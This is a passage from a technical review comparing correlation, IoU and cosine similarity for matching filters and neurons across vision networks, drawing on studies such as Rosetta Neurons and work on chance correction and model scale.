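In the first layer, Li and colleagues found partners with correlations ranging from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Average correlations were highest in that layer and lowest in the fourth. Semi-matching and one-to-one matching gave most filters the same partner, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six filters to represent faces where another uses five, so the sixth ends up with an almost unrelated partner. Kutomanov's small experiment has the same problem, as most of its paired neurons are close but two pairs have Jaccard distances above 0.75.

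Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information to check whether correlation had missed more complicated relationships. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. This supports the strongest matches, but most reasonable measures would give the same result for those pairs.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looks for counterparts in models that differ much more. It covers eight models, of which five analyse images and three generate them, and some of the five are transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The procedure has four steps:

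1. Generate 1,600 images with one of the generating models and run them through another model.
2. Enlarge the coarser of two activation maps to the size of the finer one, using bilinear interpolation.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation over all images and positions, for filters from any layer of either model.
4. Keep a pair if each filter is among the other's five nearest neighbours.

The researchers use values taken after ReLU or a similar function because these give more distinct maps. They also use correlation to find duplicates, by matching the generating model with itself and grouping filters that are among each other's five nearest neighbours. This typically leaves about 50 concepts, such as contours, colours and parts of objects.

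They then used the matches to find the input that makes a generating model reproduce a given photograph. Favoring inputs for which the matched filters produced similar maps in both models raised the average quality of the copy from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels over 5,000 photographs, where higher means closer to the original. So the matches carry some usable information, though the experiment doesn't test whether matches based on IoU would have done better or worse.

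A concept counts as shared by several models if one filter in the generating model has a match in each of the others. High correlation with that filter, like high IoU, doesn't guarantee that the matches resemble each other. If filters A and B each have a correlation of *r* with filter C, their own correlation can be as low as $2r^2 - 1$, which is 0.62 when *r* is 0.9 and slightly below zero when *r* is 0.7.

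### Chance and scale

Two unrelated filters have an expected correlation of 0, however often each is active. Cosine similarity uses the same formula but doesn't subtract the averages, so two filters with no negative activations can never score below 0, and unrelated ones have a higher expected score the more often they are active. For unrelated yes/no masks that cover shares *p* and *q* of the cells, the expected cosine is about $\sqrt{pq}$, which is 0.005 for two masks that each cover 0.5% of the cells and 0.20 for two that each cover 20%.

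Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, correct for this when they compare 162 vision models. For each model, they measure how similar its representations of 22,248 object images are to one another, then break these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every image a value of zero or more, so it resembles a filter with one number per image. They use these dimensions instead of matching individual neurons, which they consider too fine-grained to have natural counterparts in other models.

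One study scores two dimensions by their squared cosine, finds the best one-to-one matching for each pair of models, and averages each dimension's scores over the other 161 models. It corrects for chance by shuffling the order of the images in one model. The corrected scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model gave a median of 0.84, which is a realistic ceiling. Human raters found no common theme in 78% of the lowest-scoring dimensions, compared with 4% of the highest-scoring ones.

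The same correction would suit filters, even when the measure is correlation. Rerunning the whole matching on shuffled images would account for both shared position preferences and the luck of picking the best of 512 candidates.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applied the matching from *Rosetta Neurons* to much larger models. These are transformers, so their units are not convolutional filters, but in the vision models each unit still has a value at every position in the image. The researchers used 50,000 generated images and kept only pairs of neurons that were each other's best match.

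Larger models had more matches, but a smaller share of their neurons matched. The number of matches followed a power law in the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so ten times as many neurons would bring roughly three to five times as many matches. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend, which suggests that the growth doesn't come simply from having more neurons to compare.

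Dravid and colleagues propose that a neuron is easy to match if it mostly represents one important feature, and that other neurons mix many features in ways specific to their network. Consistent with this, the matched neurons became more selective in larger models. A filter without a single counterpart may still correspond to a group of filters in the other network, just as a concept in *Net2Vec* can correspond to a group of filters.

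### IoU or correlation

For yes/no masks of equal size, the two measures are almost the same. If each mask covers a share *p* of the cells and they have a fraction *s* of their cells in common, the correlation between the masks is

$$r = \frac{s-p}{1-p}$$

For tight masks this is close to *s*, which is the Dice score. An IoU of 1/3 between two 0.5% masks corresponds to a correlation of 0.50. The real difference is that researchers normally compute correlation on the original activation values. Three invented pairs of filters show how much this can matter:

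| Pair | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the same 10 of 1,000 cells, with strengths 1 to 10 in opposite orders | 0.57 | 1 |
| One shared cell with a value of 50, plus 20 separate cells each with a value of 2, out of 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| The same faint background, with separate strong peaks in 0.5% of cells | 0.67 | 0 |

In the first pair, the filters are active in the same places, but their strongest responses are in entirely different places. IoU doesn't measure this difference. Correlation falls, but stays well above zero because both filters are inactive in the same 990 cells. Grandien and colleagues found a similar pattern in real features from one type of autoencoder. Child features were consistently active together with their parents, but the strengths of parent and child were poorly correlated. They calculated the correlation only on images with an active child, so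 shared inactivity couldn't raise it.

The second pair shows how a few extreme values can determine a correlation. Without the shared cell, the correlation would be −0.02. The IoU, with a threshold of 1, treats that cell like the 40 others. The high correlation reflects an important match if the value of 50 marks the only clear example of a feature in the probe set, but an accident if that value comes from one damaged image. Recomputing the correlation without the few images that contribute most to it should show whether the match depends on them.

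Weak activations produce the third result. Both filters have the same background, which varies with a standard deviation of 1, while each filter's own peaks add 10. A shared response to overall brightness could produce such a background. Thresholding at the top 0.5% removes it, so the IoU is zero. IoU is usually the better measure here for learning what the filters detect, while correlation is better for predicting one filter's values from the other's.

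Rare features cause trouble for both measures. Suppose two filters respond to exactly the same feature, with a value of 10 wherever it appears, and each also has its own random background with a standard deviation of 1:

| Share of cells with the feature | Correlation | Correlation with the background removed | IoU, top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
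| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Correlation drops as the feature becomes rarer because the unrelated backgrounds make up a larger share of the total variation. The IoU is high only if the threshold fits the feature's size. The middle column assumes that ReLU sets the background to zero and leaves the peaks unchanged, and correlation then works equally well for all three features. Real filters won't be this clean, but the example supports the choice in *Rosetta Neurons* to compare activations after ReLU. It also shows that correlation, although it needs no threshold, still depends on choices such as whether to use activations from before or after ReLU.

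Correlation still has the considerable advantage of not needing a threshold. The IoU of two related filters can fall from 0.66 to 0.20 as the threshold tightens, while their correlation stays at 0.8. Correlation also needs only one pass through the images, because a program can add up the values, their squares and their products as it goes. It can also reveal opposite filters, since the two edge filters with reversed weights have a correlation of −1 before ReLU, whereas their masks don't overlap.

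People can check IoU by eye, because two masks drawn on a photograph show which cells the filters share. A correlation of 0.6 could come from many different patterns. Network Dissection also uses masks, so IoU makes it easier to compare a pair of filters with their labels.

None of these studies compares IoU and correlation on the same pairs of filters. The closest evidence is the 2025 comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, in which correlation ranked known labels slightly better than IoU, but that study matched neurons with labels and used one number per image. A direct test could briefly continue training a trained network, so that most filters keep their identity. The better measure would more often match each filter from before the extra training with the same filter after it.

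Cosine similarity uses activation strengths, as correlation does, but rises with shared background, as graded IoU does. The 2022 study of Concept Relevance Propagation computes it on each filter's own reference images. This is practical for sorting hundreds of filters into groups for people to inspect, but risky for declaring two filters duplicates.

Until someone runs a direct test, the choice depends mainly on the job:

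| Job | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training filters in groups | Soft IoU | Shared background counts as overlap |
| Finding near-duplicates in one layer | Pooled IoU at several thresholds | The threshold doesn't fit the feature's size |
| Shortlisting duplicates among very many units | Jaccard index over inputs, with MinHash | Ignores where in the image each unit responds |
| Sorting filters for people to inspect | Cosine similarity on reference images | Leaves out images on which the filters differ |
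| Matching filters across networks | Correlation after ReLU, with mutual nearest neighbours | A few extreme values decide the match |
| Measuring how often a feature recurs across many models | One-to-one matching, corrected for chance | Forces a partner on features that have none |
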